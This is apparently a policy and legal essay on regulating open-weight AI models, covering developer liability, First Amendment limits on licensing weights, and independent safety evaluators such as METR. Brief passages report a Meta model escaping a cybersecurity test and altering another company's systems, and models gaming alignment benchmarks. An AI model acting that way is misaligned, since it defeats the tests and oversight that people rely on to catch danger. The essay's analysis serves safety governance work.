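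Mishcon de Reya's *Examining Anthropic’s proposals for regulating open AI models* (2026) notes that there is no precedent on whether a company is negligent if its open-weight model later enables a large attack.

The July version of the FRONTIER Act could also make developers responsible for changes that others make to their published models. The Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) defines a frontier model by its training computation, including "any subsequent substantial modification". Suppose a developer publishes a model trained with 9 × 10²⁵ operations and a stranger adds another 2 × 10²⁵. The total is then 1.1 × 10²⁶, above the bill's threshold of 10²⁶, and the stranger is presumably a frontier developer. A regulator might argue that the original company is one too, since it did most of the training. The company could not have prevented the modification and may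 not know about it, so the sponsors should make clear that the duties fall on whoever made it.

Dries Buytaert proposes dividing liability by control, which would solve most ordinary cases but works less well for a catastrophe. Developers know that people will remove the safeguards, so they can foresee the modified version, and an anonymous modifier could never compensate thousands of victims. For that kind of harm, testing models before release is more useful than suing afterwards.

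### The argument of July 2026

In July 2026, while American officials were considering a ban on Chinese models, AI companies argued publicly about how to treat open weights. Nvidia organised an open letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), published on 24 July. Its signers said that open weights let small firms and universities use advanced AI without training their own, create competition across the industry, and protect customers from dependence on one supplier. They warned that premature restrictions would stifle competition or push innovation overseas.

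The signers acknowledged that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", because the developer loses control at release and modified versions are hard to trace. They answered that defenders need models as capable as the attackers' and that outside researchers can find flaws in an open model. They added that relying on a few closed models is also dangerous, since a breach or failure at one company could affect a great many people.

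Anthropic's Dario Amodei replied a few days later. He called open-weight models without dangerous capabilities "a public good" and agreed with the signers about access, competition and customer control. His greatest fear was that an authoritarian government would build more powerful AI than the United States, and he thought this danger was the same whether or not the weights were open. He proposed tighter controls on chips and action against industrial-scale distillation instead.

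Amodei's second fear was misuse, and he did think open weights could be riskier there, but he opposed deciding the question in advance. He wanted every sufficiently capable model, open or closed, to go through mandatory tests for cyber, biological and alignment risks, with the results used to judge whether openness adds danger and whether developers can reduce it. He rejected the signers' confidence that wide access helps defenders more than attackers, and thought the opposite at least as likely.

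Both sides wanted rules based on evidence but differed over what to do before there is any. The signers favoured protections "tied to real and demonstrated harms", which in practice allows publication until something goes wrong. Amodei would delay publication until the developer has run the tests. His approach is safer for a harm like an epidemic, because the first demonstrated harm could be the epidemic itself. It is also slower and more expensive, including for many models that would turn out to be harmless.

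Mishcon de Reya accepts most of Amodei's security argument but points out that a rich laboratory can afford testing more easily than a small open-source team. It considers his exemption for less capable models the right structure, but says AI companies should not set the threshold alone. It also doubts that keeping weights closed does more than delay the spread of capabilities.

Mike Masnick was much harsher in Techdirt's *Anthropic Says It’s Against A Ban On Open Weight Models* (2026). He noted that Anthropic had never released an open-weight model, and his headline accused it of wanting to ban everything that makes such models good. Masnick considers distillation a form of learning, and thinks restrictions would lead developers to build the next generation of software on foreign models. His objections are fairly strong against a broad crackdown on distillation but much weaker against Amodei's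 case for testing, because a developer could distill models freely and still test the result.

Anthropic has a commercial interest in burdening free competitors. But Hashim considers the company's October draft bill much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, and he attributes this weakness to Anthropic's business interests too. Light rules for everyone are a poor way to keep small rivals out of the market, so his accusation does not fit well with the accusation that Anthropic wants to burden free competitors.

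The letter's signers also had critics. MacCarthy agrees that a ban would be a terrible idea but thinks the industry's campaign "overshot its mark" by helping to win an exemption from safety review. In August the Trump administration completed a voluntary testing programme. Ramkumar (2026) reported in The Wall Street Journal, in *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review*, that only makers of the most advanced closed American models would submit them before release, and that American open-weight models were exempt regardless of their capabilities. In October the Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* (2026) proposed a legal safe harbour for open weights.

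The August exemption could have strange results, as in Meta's case. Meta's closed model Muse Spark 1.1 escaped a cybersecurity test because of a contractor's mistake and altered another company's internal systems. Meta planned to publish the weights of the next version, Muse Spark 1.2. MacCarthy asks why that plan should excuse Meta from testing the new version as rigorously as the old one. There is no good reason it should, since an undiscovered fault is harder to correct once the weights are published.

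Developers can remove an open model's safeguards before testing it, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss. This is the best response to the common objection that testing an open model is pointless because anyone can remove its safeguards. MacCarthy responds instead that people can also remove safeguards from closed models, through distillation or fine-tuning. That comparison is weak, because a company that offers fine-tuning on its own servers can inspect the training data and close the customer's account.

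### Equal duties, equal risk or equal cost

Almost everyone in this debate can claim to want equal treatment, because people mean different things by it. Suppose one company publishes the weights of Larch-2 and another sells access to Alder, an imaginary closed model with the same abilities. Without safeguards, each model would have a 1% chance per year of contributing to a catastrophe. Trained refusals, monitoring and account closures reduce Alder's risk to 0.1%. Refusals deter only careless users of Larch-2, so its risk falls only to 0.8%.

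A complete set of tests costs $5 million. Alder's developer has revenue of $1 billion a year, and Larch-2's has $10 million.

| What the law makes equal | Alder, closed | Larch-2, open |
|---|---|---|
| The duty: test the model and train it to refuse | Complies; 0.1% risk remains | Complies; 0.8% risk remains |
| The remaining risk: no more than 0.2% | Passes | Fails unless the developer makes the model itself less dangerous |
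| The cost: 0.5% of revenue | Spends $5 million on tests | Spends $50,000 on tests |

With equal duties, both companies do the same work, but the public faces eight times as much risk from Larch-2. SB 53 comes closest to this approach, although its revenue threshold takes some account of cost. Equal duties are a reasonable choice for a law about disclosure.

If open and closed models may carry only the same remaining risk, an open-weight model has to be safer in itself, because its developer cannot add protection later. MacCarthy seems to want this, since he would make companies reduce risks to acceptable levels whether or not they publish the weights. Amodei's proposal would have the same effect if every model has to meet the same limit. Open developers can fairly say that such a rule would stop them more often, but the reason would be a difference in danger, and they could respond by filtering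 the training data or publishing a less capable version.

The rule would be less strict if it limited marginal risk instead of total risk. It would then allow most open-weight models that trail the best existing ones, but still block a model with a large jump in dangerous ability.

Equal cost is the fairest rule for small developers but the worst guide to safety, since $50,000 would not pay for a serious test of Larch-2. Mishcon de Reya's concern is still a good one, and a government can address it without lowering the standard by exempting weak models altogether and paying for some of the testing itself. CAISI and AISI already test open-weight models at public expense, but usually after release, when it is too late to withhold the weights over a bad result.

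For mass-casualty harms, equal remaining risk is the most defensible standard, because an epidemic does the same harm whether the model that helped cause it was open or closed. Under this standard, Meta would have to repeat the Muse Spark 1.1 tests on version 1.2 and also test the new model as an attacker might modify it, since a model that is safe enough to host might not be safe enough to publish.

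## Free-speech limits on licensing the publication of weights

A safety test before release protects people only if the developer has to wait for the result. A law that makes the developer wait in effect requires a licence to publish, and American courts are very reluctant to allow such requirements for speech. As of early December 2026, no court appears to have ruled on whether model weights are speech. No federal statute in force requires a permit to publish weights, so the government has not had to defend such a requirement.

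### Prior restraint

The First Amendment to the US Constitution stops the government from abridging the freedom of speech, but it allows penalties for some kinds of speech. If a newspaper libels a surgeon, she can sue it afterwards. A rule that made the newspaper show every article to an official before publishing it would be a prior restraint. The U.S. Supreme Court wrote in *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a film censorship case, that there is a heavy presumption against such rules.

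When publishing an article requires a licence, an official can suppress it simply by being slow, and the public may never see it. If the law instead relies on penalties after publication, readers see the article and a court decides whether it broke the law. This reasoning applies poorly to model weights because a later penalty cannot undo their release, which is the government's best argument for licensing them.

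A court would first ask whether the First Amendment covers weights. If it does, the government only has to justify its restriction under free-speech rules. The First Amendment covers a protest march, for example, but a city can still keep the march off the highway.

### The cases on computer code

In the 1990s the US government required a licence to export strong encryption software, and posting it online could count as export. Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician, had written an encryption program called Snuffle as a doctoral student at Berkeley. The State Department refused him permission to publish either the program or his paper about it, and he sued.

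In the Ninth Circuit's *Bernstein v. U.S. Dept. of Justice* (1999), two of three appeal judges held that encryption source code was expressive, because cryptographers used it to explain ideas and check each other's work. Source code is the words and symbols that programmers write and read. The judges gave no opinion on object code, the ones and zeros that a computer translates source code into and then runs. They also objected that the licensing rules gave officials boundless discretion and lacked safeguards such as prompt decisions, according to LexPlug's *Bernstein v. United States Department of Justice*.

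The Ninth Circuit's opinion in Bernstein's favor has no legal force, because the court withdrew it nearly five months later so that a larger panel could rehear the case. The rehearing never took place. Rozenshtein (2024), in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*, says the State Department settled and let Bernstein post his work.

In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a professor who wanted to put encryption code on his website challenged the federal export rules on encryption software. The Sixth Circuit held that the First Amendment protects source code. It compared code to a musical score, which most people can't read but musicians use to communicate. Because code also controls what a computer does, the judges chose intermediate scrutiny, which is easier for the government to satisfy than strict scrutiny. They sent the case back to the lower court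 without deciding whether the rules met that test.

*Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001) concerned a program that unlocked copy-protected DVDs. The Second Circuit accepted that both source code and object code can be speech when programmers share them with each other. It still upheld a ban on posting the program, because the law applied to the program's ability to make a computer decrypt a disc, and that ability was not speech.

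So the slogan "code is speech", which people often trace to these cases, claims too much. A more recent ruling makes this explicit. New Jersey made it a crime to give unlicensed residents files that program a 3D printer to make a gun. In the Third Circuit's *Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey* (2026), the judges held that the First Amendment does not cover purely functional code. Whoever wants protection has to show that the particular use of the code communicates ideas. A court should look at:

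- the technical form of the code;
- how people use it;
- who is communicating with whom, or with what;
- the code's purpose;
- what, if anything, it communicates.

The gun-file publisher lost because its complaint lacked these facts. Bloomberg Law's *Ghost Gun Coding-as-Speech Loss Holds Line on Tech Regulation* (2026) describes the ruling as improving technology companies' chances of protecting their code. The ruling seems more likely to hurt a company that publishes weights, because the company would have to explain what a list of several hundred billion numbers communicates.

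### The argument that weights are speech

Paradis (2024), in *Regulations Targeting Large Language Models Warrant Strict Scrutiny Under the First Amendment*, thinks the First Amendment could limit licensing requirements for publishing weights. He points out that weights are data, while the algorithms that run a model are separate instructions. The data represent a huge collection of human writing, and people chose what went into it and how much each part should count.

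In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court treated "a curated compilation of speech" by other people as protected expression, even when a company uses algorithms to curate it. Paradis argues that a language model is such a compilation. A model trained only on Fox News transcripts would answer very differently from one trained on MSNBC, so the developer's choice of training data gives the model a point of view. The Chinese government also appears to believe that models carry ideas, since its audits examine their training data and answers.

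Paradis argues that weights can be protected speech even though nobody can read them. People can't read the pits on a compact disc or the bytes of a digital photograph either, and need an algorithm to turn them into something they can understand. Courts also fully protect music, which need not state any definite idea. He thinks a law aimed at the size, development or distribution of language models must pass strict scrutiny. He would leave the government more room to regulate algorithms and dangerous uses, and would not extend the argument to models of protein folding.

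### The argument that weights are functional

In an article published a few months before Paradis's, Rozenshtein argues that weights work as instructions to a machine. A programmer can read a short piece of source code and see the idea in it, but even an expert learns almost nothing from reading a model's weights, so weights are much more like object code. Trevino and Nikolich reach the same conclusion in *Securing the Weights* (2026) and classify distributing weights as conduct.

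Rozenshtein argues that weights do not become speech just because a researcher can learn something from them about how models work. A locksmith can learn how padlocks work by studying one, an example Rozenshtein borrows from the law professor Orin Kerr, but that does not make padlocks speech. If it did, the First Amendment would cover every object and every act.

Peter Salib, Doni Bloomfield and Rozenshtein also argue in Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* that no person writes the weights, because a training process sets them. They add that developers design a general model to be able to say almost anything, including things that nobody at the company knows or believes.

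The best objection to comparing model weights with a photograph is that running R1 gives the user an answer to a question DeepSeek never saw, while decoding a photograph shows the viewer the picture the photographer took. The objection that weights are unreadable is weaker, for the reason Paradis gives.

The functional argument seems stronger for an ordinary release, since most people download a model to use it, but it allows for exceptions. If a university published the weights of a small model so that other laboratories could check a finding about how models store facts, it would be doing something close to what the cryptographers did with source code. Under the Third Circuit's test, the university might win where DeepSeek would lose. Rozenshtein also accepts that restricting weights could violate the rights of people who need a model in order to speak, though he notes that most users can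 use a hosted one.

### Protection that depends on the government's reason

Courts may not have to choose between these positions. Salib and his co-authors think the key question is whether a law restricts weights because of what they do or because of what they express. If Congress banned Larch-2, the imaginary open-weight model, because it helps people grow viruses, the law would probably face intermediate scrutiny at most. The government would then have to show that the restriction serves an important interest unrelated to suppressing speech, and burdens speech no more than necessary. A ban on Larch-2 for criticising the president would fail whether or not weights are speech.

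This view fits *Corley* well, and a court will probably adopt something like it. But a language model's main function is to produce text, so an official who tests whether Larch-2 helps with viruses has to read its answers and object to the information in them, which looks a lot like regulating content.

In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), the Supreme Court upheld a ban on giving expert advice to terrorist groups. The government argued that the ban regulated conduct, but the Court applied a more demanding test because the ban depended on what the advisers said. A licensing requirement that covered only help with mass-casualty weapons might survive in the same way.

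Lawyers also disagree about whether a model's answers are speech. TechFreedom's *Why the First Amendment Protects AI* (2026) bases its case for protection partly on the public's right to receive information. Alexander Tsesis, a law professor, stresses that models lack the intention and consciousness of human speakers, according to Legal Theory Blog's *Tsesis on Algorithmic Models and the Freedom of Speech* (2026).

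### What courts had decided by December 2026

The closest pending case concerns gun files. Defense Distributed (2026) has asked the Supreme Court to decide whether the First Amendment covers communicative code automatically or only when there are further signs of expressiveness. New Jersey at first declined to respond, then filed a response on 25 November at the Court's request, according to the docket for the U.S. Supreme Court's *Defense Distributed v. Davenport* (2026). The justices had not yet said whether they would hear the case. If they do, their ruling could largely settle which test applies to weights.

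A case about AI image tools also left the free-speech question undecided. Elon Musk's xAI challenged a Minnesota law that lets the state fine companies $500,000 per violation for enabling AI-generated nude images of real people. On 4 September, Judge Donovan Frank refused to suspend the law because xAI had not shown immediate, irreparable harm, according to MLex's *xAI loses bid to block Minnesota's AI nudification law* (2026).

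People who want courts to protect AI as speech were still looking for a good test case in June. Dean Ball, a former White House AI adviser, asked which facts would best show that creating, distributing and using frontier AI is protected expression, and who outside the AI companies could sue. thezvi quotes him in *The Once And Future Fable #5*.

### If weights are speech: a licence under *Freedman*

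In 1962 Ronald Freedman, who owned a cinema in Baltimore, refused to submit a film to Maryland's censors. He chose an unobjectionable one, *Revenge at Daybreak*, to test the law, according to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *Freedman v. Maryland*. The state convicted him, but the Supreme Court reversed the conviction. The Court still allowed film licensing, but required safeguards against delay and error.

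Suppose Congress creates a Weights Office and requires its permission to publish any model with more than 20 billion weights. The developer of Larch-2 applies on 1 March.

The office needs a short deadline. If it is 30 days, the office has to issue the licence or go to court by 31 March. Maryland's law set no time limit for its censors. In 1968 the U.S. Supreme Court rejected a film ordinance that allowed 50 to 57 days before the case reached a judge. Testing a model takes longer than watching a film, so judges might allow the office more time. But some tests can be done within a short deadline, since the American and British institutes published their joint assessment of Kimi K3 about two weeks after Moonshot announced the model.

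If the licensing office does nothing by the deadline, it cannot treat its silence as a refusal. Officials would dislike this because a missed deadline could put a dangerous model on the internet permanently, so they would probably sue whenever they were unsure about a model.

Suppose the office decides on 30 March that Larch-2 is too dangerous. If weights are speech, the office has to go to court and prove it, perhaps with an experiment showing that Larch-2 helps volunteers much more than existing models do. Under Maryland's system the cinema owner had to sue and persuade the judge, which was one of the faults the U.S. Supreme Court found. Safety licences usually require the applicant to prove safety, as a drug company must for a new drug. An earlier version of California's vetoed SB 1047 also put the work on developers, who would have had to either certify that they had reasonably excluded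 certain hazardous abilities or take precautions against dangerous use, as Salib and his co-authors explained in Lawfare.

While the court considers the case, the law may bar publication of the weights, but only to preserve the status quo and for the shortest workable period. A brief hold is easy to defend here because a ruling for the office would be useless if the weights were already public.

The developer also needs a prompt final decision from a judge. In the only Maryland appeal with a reported timetable, the first ruling took four months and final clearance of the film took six. In six months, rivals might publish better models than Larch-2, so the developer could win its case and still lose most of the value of the release.

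These steps would make the procedure fair, but the office would still need a good enough reason to refuse a license. Film censors could rely on the rule that obscenity has no constitutional protection. The Weights Office would need to show that Larch-2 falls into a similar unprotected category, such as speech integral to a crime, or that the refusal passes strict scrutiny. In 1979 a federal judge did temporarily stop the magazine *The Progressive* from publishing an article on how hydrogen bombs work, but the government dropped the case after similar information appeared elsewhere. Any licensing office would face the same problem if another company published a model like Larch-2.

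Maryland rewrote its law after *Freedman*, adding prompt judicial review and putting the burden of proof on the censors. In a later case, a dissenting U.S. Supreme Court justice still objected to all censorship, partly because cost and delay discourage people from challenging the censors. That cost and delay would be a problem for a university laboratory, but less of one for Meta.

In *Thomas v. Chicago Park District* (2002), the Supreme Court held that the *Freedman* procedure does not apply to a permit system that ignores the content of speech, such as permits for large events in a park. The Weights Office would argue that it is also exempt because it considers only a model's function. The argument is plausible for a rule about hacking tools that run by themselves, but weaker for a test that involves reading a model's answers about viruses.

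### If weights are not speech

The government would then have much more freedom. It could make the developer prove that Larch-2 was safe, take several months to decide, and leave it to the developer to sue, but two limits would remain.

Due process is the constitutional rule that the government must use fair procedures before it takes away liberty or property. It also requires laws to be clear enough for people to tell what they forbid. In the gun-file case, the Third Circuit rejected the argument that New Jersey's law was too vague, because the crime depended on a factual question, whether a file could program a printer to make a gun part. A licence requirement for models with more than 20 billion weights would easily pass that test, but a criminal ban on publishing "unacceptably dangerous" models might be too vague. A developer who is refused a licence should also normally get the reasons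 and a chance to answer them, although in an emergency that chance can come after the order.

The other limit is statutory authority, since an agency has only the powers Congress gives it. In a May 2026 podcast on Lawfare, Ball discussed why the executive branch lacks clear authority to make AI companies submit models for vetting before release. Since 2024, judges have not had to accept an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute. They also expect especially clear statutory language before an agency takes on a question of great economic and political importance. A general permit system for publishing AI models would probably raise such a question.

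Export-control law is the closest existing power to a licensing requirement for publishing weights, but controlling what foreigners receive differs from licensing publication at home. Congress has exempted export-control decisions from most of the usual court review of agency action, so constitutional claims matter more there. A developer has fewer of those claims if its weights are not speech.

### Building the safeguards in regardless

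Legislators have to write a law before they know whether weights are speech. Vagle proposed in October 2026 that any licensing system for weights should include First Amendment protections either way. In *Governing AI R&D*, Mark and Scher (2025) conclude that the First Amendment probably does not protect weights, but they still classify a restriction on open release as an administrative prior restraint.

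Vagle's proposal is a sensible precaution. If Congress omits the safeguards and a court later holds that weights are speech, the court could strike down the licensing requirement, possibly in a dispute over a model that really is dangerous. Including safeguards that turn out to be unnecessary would mean some extra legal spending and require the government to work faster than it otherwise had to.

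The main drawback is that the office bears the burden of proof. This matters little when it has good evidence of danger. But if it has only 30 days to test a new kind of model, it may be unable to prove a danger that exists, and the weights will be released. Congress could reduce this risk by requiring developers to give the office access well before the planned release, so that most of the testing is finished before the 30 days begin. It could also require licences for only the few most capable models, which would give the office more time for each one.

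### Foreign weights and emergency powers

Moonshot itself could not easily bring a free-speech case over K3, because the Supreme Court held in 2020 that foreign organisations operating abroad have no First Amendment rights. An American host or user would have to sue, and could rely on a 1965 case in which the Court struck down a law requiring the post office to hold foreign communist propaganda until the addressee asked for it.

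Publishers of model weights might have a better argument under an ordinary statute than under the First Amendment. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act lets the president restrict dealings with foreign countries and companies after declaring an emergency. Many sanctions depend on it, as does the Commerce Department's power over foreign technology in American supply chains. In 1988 Congress excluded "information or informational materials" from the president's power under the act, and in 1994 it made clear that the format and the means of transmission do not matter. The statute's examples include films, photographs, compact discs and news feeds. The list is open-ended and does not mention model weights.

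A file of numbers is information in the ordinary sense, and the exclusion does not require a human message. It could therefore cover weights even if they do not count as speech. The government would answer that Congress meant to protect things people read, watch or listen to, while K3 is a tool. It could also point out that the Commerce Department used the same emergency powers to ban Kaspersky's antivirus software, but that does not show that a court would agree about weights.

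The two TikTok rulings from 2020 help Hugging Face less than they seem to, because the judges protected the videos that users exchanged through the app and did not hold that the app's own code was informational material. When someone in Ohio runs K3 on her own computer, the answers are generated there, so nobody imports them. Hugging Face would therefore have to persuade a court that the weights themselves are informational material.

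Even then, the exclusion would generally not cover unfinished works under the Treasury's sanctions rules, so downloading K3 might be exempt but paying Moonshot to train a custom version might not be. The exclusion also does not limit the Entity List, which rests on a separate export-control statute. Congress could also pass a new law against particular foreign models, as it did with TikTok in 2024. The Supreme Court upheld the TikTok law in January 2025, after assuming without deciding that the First Amendment applied.

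## Independent evaluation as evidence

A government that wants to stop a release has to rely mostly on tests. The developer usually runs these tests and loses money if the results are bad. Several laws and bills therefore provide for an independent evaluator, a body outside the company that tests the model or checks the company's own work. How much the evaluator's report proves depends on who chose the evaluator, who paid it, what it had access to and who can read the report.

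### What a judge would ask about a test

Suppose the US government asks a federal judge to block Larch-2, the imaginary open-weight model. Its main evidence is an evaluator's report that the model helps people grow viruses. The judge has to decide whether the report is reliable enough to use. Since the Supreme Court's *Daubert* decision of 1993, federal judges have asked whether others can test the method, whether experts have reviewed it, how often it is wrong, and whether specialists accept it. Agencies can act on less formal evidence, but these are good questions for them too.

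Hacking tests do fairly well on this list because an attack program either takes over the machine or it doesn't, and the other side's expert can rerun it. Biology is harder because testers have to use a safe stand-in and then argue that it resembles the real task. Tests for loss of control are the weakest. Ajeya Cotra writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that no settled methods exist for measuring whether a powerful system would try to escape human control, and that a model may do well on alignment benchmarks only because its training taught it to game them.

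In June, the Institute for Security and Technology criticised the federal framework for relying on third-party audits and severe-risk evaluations whose methods do not yet exist. Ordering more audits won't solve that problem, but a law can at least require reports that another expert could check. These would state the exact version tested, any changes made to it, the tools used, the number of attempts, and both failures and successes.

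### Who evaluates, and who reads the result

President Trump signed an executive order on 2 June 2026 that set up voluntary federal reviews of new frontier models (Roll Call, 2026). The August guidelines exempt American open-weight models from these reviews.

The FRONTIER Act, a bill that has not left committee, includes two kinds of outside check. One, in the July text from the U.S. House of Representatives, would require "large" developers to hire an auditor every year to check whether they had followed their own safety plans. A developer is "large" if it has more than $50 million in revenue and has spent at least $1 billion on AI over three years. The audit is a modest check because a company with a weak plan could pass it easily.

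A "very large" developer, with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over the same period, would also have to hire an evaluator licensed by the Commerce Department. The evaluator would judge whether the company's plan and precautions were good enough. At least every six months, it would report to the department and the company at the same time, which would make it harder for the company to soften the findings before the department sees them.

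Anthropic's draft bill, which is not law either, would place fewer requirements on evaluators. They would register with the Commerce Department, but Stanciuc reports that they could certify themselves and would need no licence. Both texts give an evaluator 72 hours to report an imminent danger. The 72 hours start when the evaluator concludes that such a danger exists under the FRONTIER Act, but only when it completes the assessment under Anthropic's draft, according to Bot Mutiny. On a literal reading of the draft, an evaluator that discovered the danger in week two of an eleven-week assessment could wait nine weeks before the 72 hours started.

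The European Commission appoints a standing panel of independent experts. Under Article 90 of the AI Act, the panel can send a "qualified alert" to the Commission's AI Office if it has reason to suspect that a general-purpose model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level or belongs in the systemic-risk class. The alert must set out the facts and reasons, and the panel may include information it gathered itself. The Commission can then demand documents or evaluate the model with the help of outside experts. "Reason to suspect" is a low standard, suitable for opening an investigation, but an alert alone would be poor evidence for a ban.

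| Scheme | Status in December 2026 | Who evaluates | Who chooses the evaluator | Who gets the findings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive order of 2 June | In force; voluntary | Federal agencies | Government | Government |
| Anthropic's draft | Not law | Registered private evaluators | Probably the developer, which may pay | Commerce Department, if a danger is imminent |
| FRONTIER Act, annual audit | Bill; not law | Any competent outside auditor | Developer | Developer first; officials and the public get a redacted report |
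| FRONTIER Act, very large developers | Bill; not law | Licensed private evaluators | Developer | Commerce Department and developer together; the public gets a redacted report |
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft; not law | Government evaluators inside the company | Government | Government |
| EU scientific panel | In force | Independent experts | European Commission | AI Office |

Some states have gone further than Congress. Governor Gavin Newsom of California has signed two bills on evaluators, according to the privacy association IAPP. SB 813 requires a state agency to designate independent verification organisations by 1 January 2028 to assess new frontier models. AB 1405 requires the agency to set up a registry of AI auditors by 2029, intended to keep unregistered firms from selling the audits the law covers. Illinois legislators also passed SB 315, which includes a requirement for third-party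 audits. Zweifel-Keegan identifies this requirement as the main difference between SB 315 and the laws in California and New York.

### When the tested company pays

An evaluator that depends on a developer's fees has a reason to please that developer. Anthropic's draft forbids payment that depends on the result, and the FRONTIER Act does the same for its annual audits. This prevents a developer from paying a bonus for a pass, but the developer can still hire a different evaluator the next year if it dislikes the result.

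Financial auditing has long had this conflict of interest. In 2000 the energy company Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, about $25 million for the audit and $27 million for consulting and other work. Andersen approved accounts that hid large debts, and Enron went bankrupt in 2001. Congress responded in 2002. It barred auditors from selling most consulting services to the companies they audit, moved the choice of auditor from managers to a committee of the board, and created a public body to inspect audit firms, though companies still pay for their own audits.

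Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, expects the same pressure under Anthropic's draft. According to Stanciuc, Bullock warned that without licensing, auditors would compete to offer the least demanding checks at the lowest price. Fathom, a group that advocates independent verification, also supports competition but prefers the FRONTIER Act's version, in which the government can revoke evaluators' licences. An evaluator could lose its licence if models it had verified proved too risky, unless it had identified the problem and the developer had failed to fix it.

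The threat of losing a licence is useful, but bad work may take years to show. Suppose a careless evaluator approves ten models, each with a 1% yearly chance of causing a catastrophe. There is about a 90% chance (0.99¹⁰) that nothing happens in the first year and the evaluator looks competent. The bill partly addresses this by letting officials order a further assessment at any time to reproduce the findings, but they would have to use this power often for evaluators to worry about it. Lawsuits by victims would add little deterrence, since the bill protects licensed evaluators from them except over death or serious injury caused by wilful misconduct.

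A stronger remedy would take the choice of evaluator away from the developer. The best evidence for this comes from factories in Gujarat, India, which used to choose and pay the auditors who measured their pollution. In an experiment published in 2013, the economist Esther Duflo and her colleagues gave about half the factories in the study a randomly assigned auditor, who earned a fixed fee from a central fund and faced spot checks. These auditors gave far fewer false passes, and the factories they audited polluted less. The researchers changed several things at once, so it's hard to tell which mattered most. Pollution is also much easier to measure than catastrophic risk.

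The Commerce Department could run a similar system by collecting fees from developers and assigning licensed evaluators itself. The main difficulty would be the supply of evaluators, because random assignment adds little if only three or four organisations can competently test a frontier model. An evaluator new to a company also needs time to understand its systems.

METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, avoids the conflict of interest that comes with being paid by the companies it assesses. Its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* says that METR takes no compensation for its risk assessments, though companies have given it access to their models and free use of them. This is better than charging a fee, but it makes the number of assessments depend on donors.

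### What inside access allowed the public to see

In October 2026 Anthropic began giving METR's staff nearly the same access as its own employees. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company can't publish everything relevant to its safety work, because some of it could help malicious people and some is commercially sensitive. The company therefore wants outsiders to see that material and report their conclusions. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR employees received company equipment, workspace and access to internal tools. Anthropic gave up any veto over METR's reports but can still require some redactions.

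The first large report, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), came out on 5 November. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR worked on it for eleven weeks with the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff and held about fifteen interviews. The report found that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before, but it also disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it aimed to remove information that could speed up other developers.

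METR had the right to disclose that redactions had occurred and whether its findings depended on them, and it published a table of the evidence it could and could not discuss. This is much better than silent editing. Even so, readers have to take METR's reasoning largely on trust, which a court would be reluctant to do with an expert witness. METR also acknowledges that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations.

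Two weeks earlier, METR had published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) under older terms that let Anthropic veto the whole document. According to the review, Anthropic redacted nothing. The reviewers had worked only from the company's internal risk report, so they had seen fewer secrets. Better access can therefore lead to more redaction, even when the company has less control over publication.

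OpenAI made similar agreements in mid-November with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. According to its announcement, *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, these organisations publish independently within an agreed scope, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays. A month's delay would do little harm to a study of general trends, but it could make a report on an open-weight model useless if the weights were released in the meantime.

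Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and Gyges doubts that these staff would pass the independence test for accountants. He also objects that METR has too few people and that Anthropic can withdraw METR's access at any time.

The objection about withdrawal seems the most serious. Friendships did not stop METR from disagreeing with Anthropic in public. METR's companion *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) accepted that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low but said they might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. But a voluntary evaluator that expects to lose its access may choose its words more carefully, and only a law can rule that out. Under the FRONTIER Act, a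 very large developer that refused access to a licensed evaluator could owe up to $1 million a day.

The bill also separates what officials see from what the public sees. A developer could redact the public version of a licensed evaluator's report to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety and a few other interests, but would have to describe and justify what it removed. If an official thought a redaction went too far, the Commerce Department would have 30 days to review it. The department could also read the full report on request. The rules for the annual audits are unclear, because one clause gives the department a redacted report and another seems to require an unredacted copy. The sponsors should clarify in their updated text which version the department receives.

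Cotra wants the evidence itself to be public, even if officials have full access, because researchers cannot develop good standards if everyone has to rely on private judgement. This argument is strong while the methods are this immature. It is weaker for evidence such as a working recipe for a weapon, which no report should publish.

### Testing the versions other people will make

An evaluator of an open-weight model has to test the versions of it that other people could plausibly make. At a minimum, they should remove its refusals, train it further on the dangerous subject, connect it to search and other tools, and let it reason for as long as an attacker could afford to run it.

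"Plausibly" needs a limit, since with enough money anyone could turn a weak model into a strong one. A law could set a compute budget for the tester. Larch-2 took 1.8 × 10²⁴ operations to train, so a budget of 1% would be 1.8 × 10²² operations. A modern chip running at 7.5 × 10¹⁴ operations a second would need about 6,700 hours for that, which would cost roughly $33,000 at a rental price of $5 an hour. Many criminal groups could pay this, so it is a reasonable minimum. The budget should be larger for harms that only a government-backed group could cause.

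The EU AI Act, which is in force, requires adversarial testing of systemic-risk models but does not specify which modifications to try. California's vetoed SB 1047 would have required developers to explain how their tests assessed the risks of later modifications.

The FRONTIER Act lists releasing a model's weights as an example of a "substantial modification", so a company that had been hosting a model would normally have to publish a new report, with its risk assessments, when it released the weights. But the company could publish the report at the same time as the weights, too late for anyone to act on it. The licensed evaluators' six-monthly schedule has the same weakness, because a company could publish a model the day after one report, months before the next. For open weights, the evaluation should be finished before the upload. Without a change to the bill, the Commerce Department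 could also require tests of modified versions in its minimum standards for assessments.

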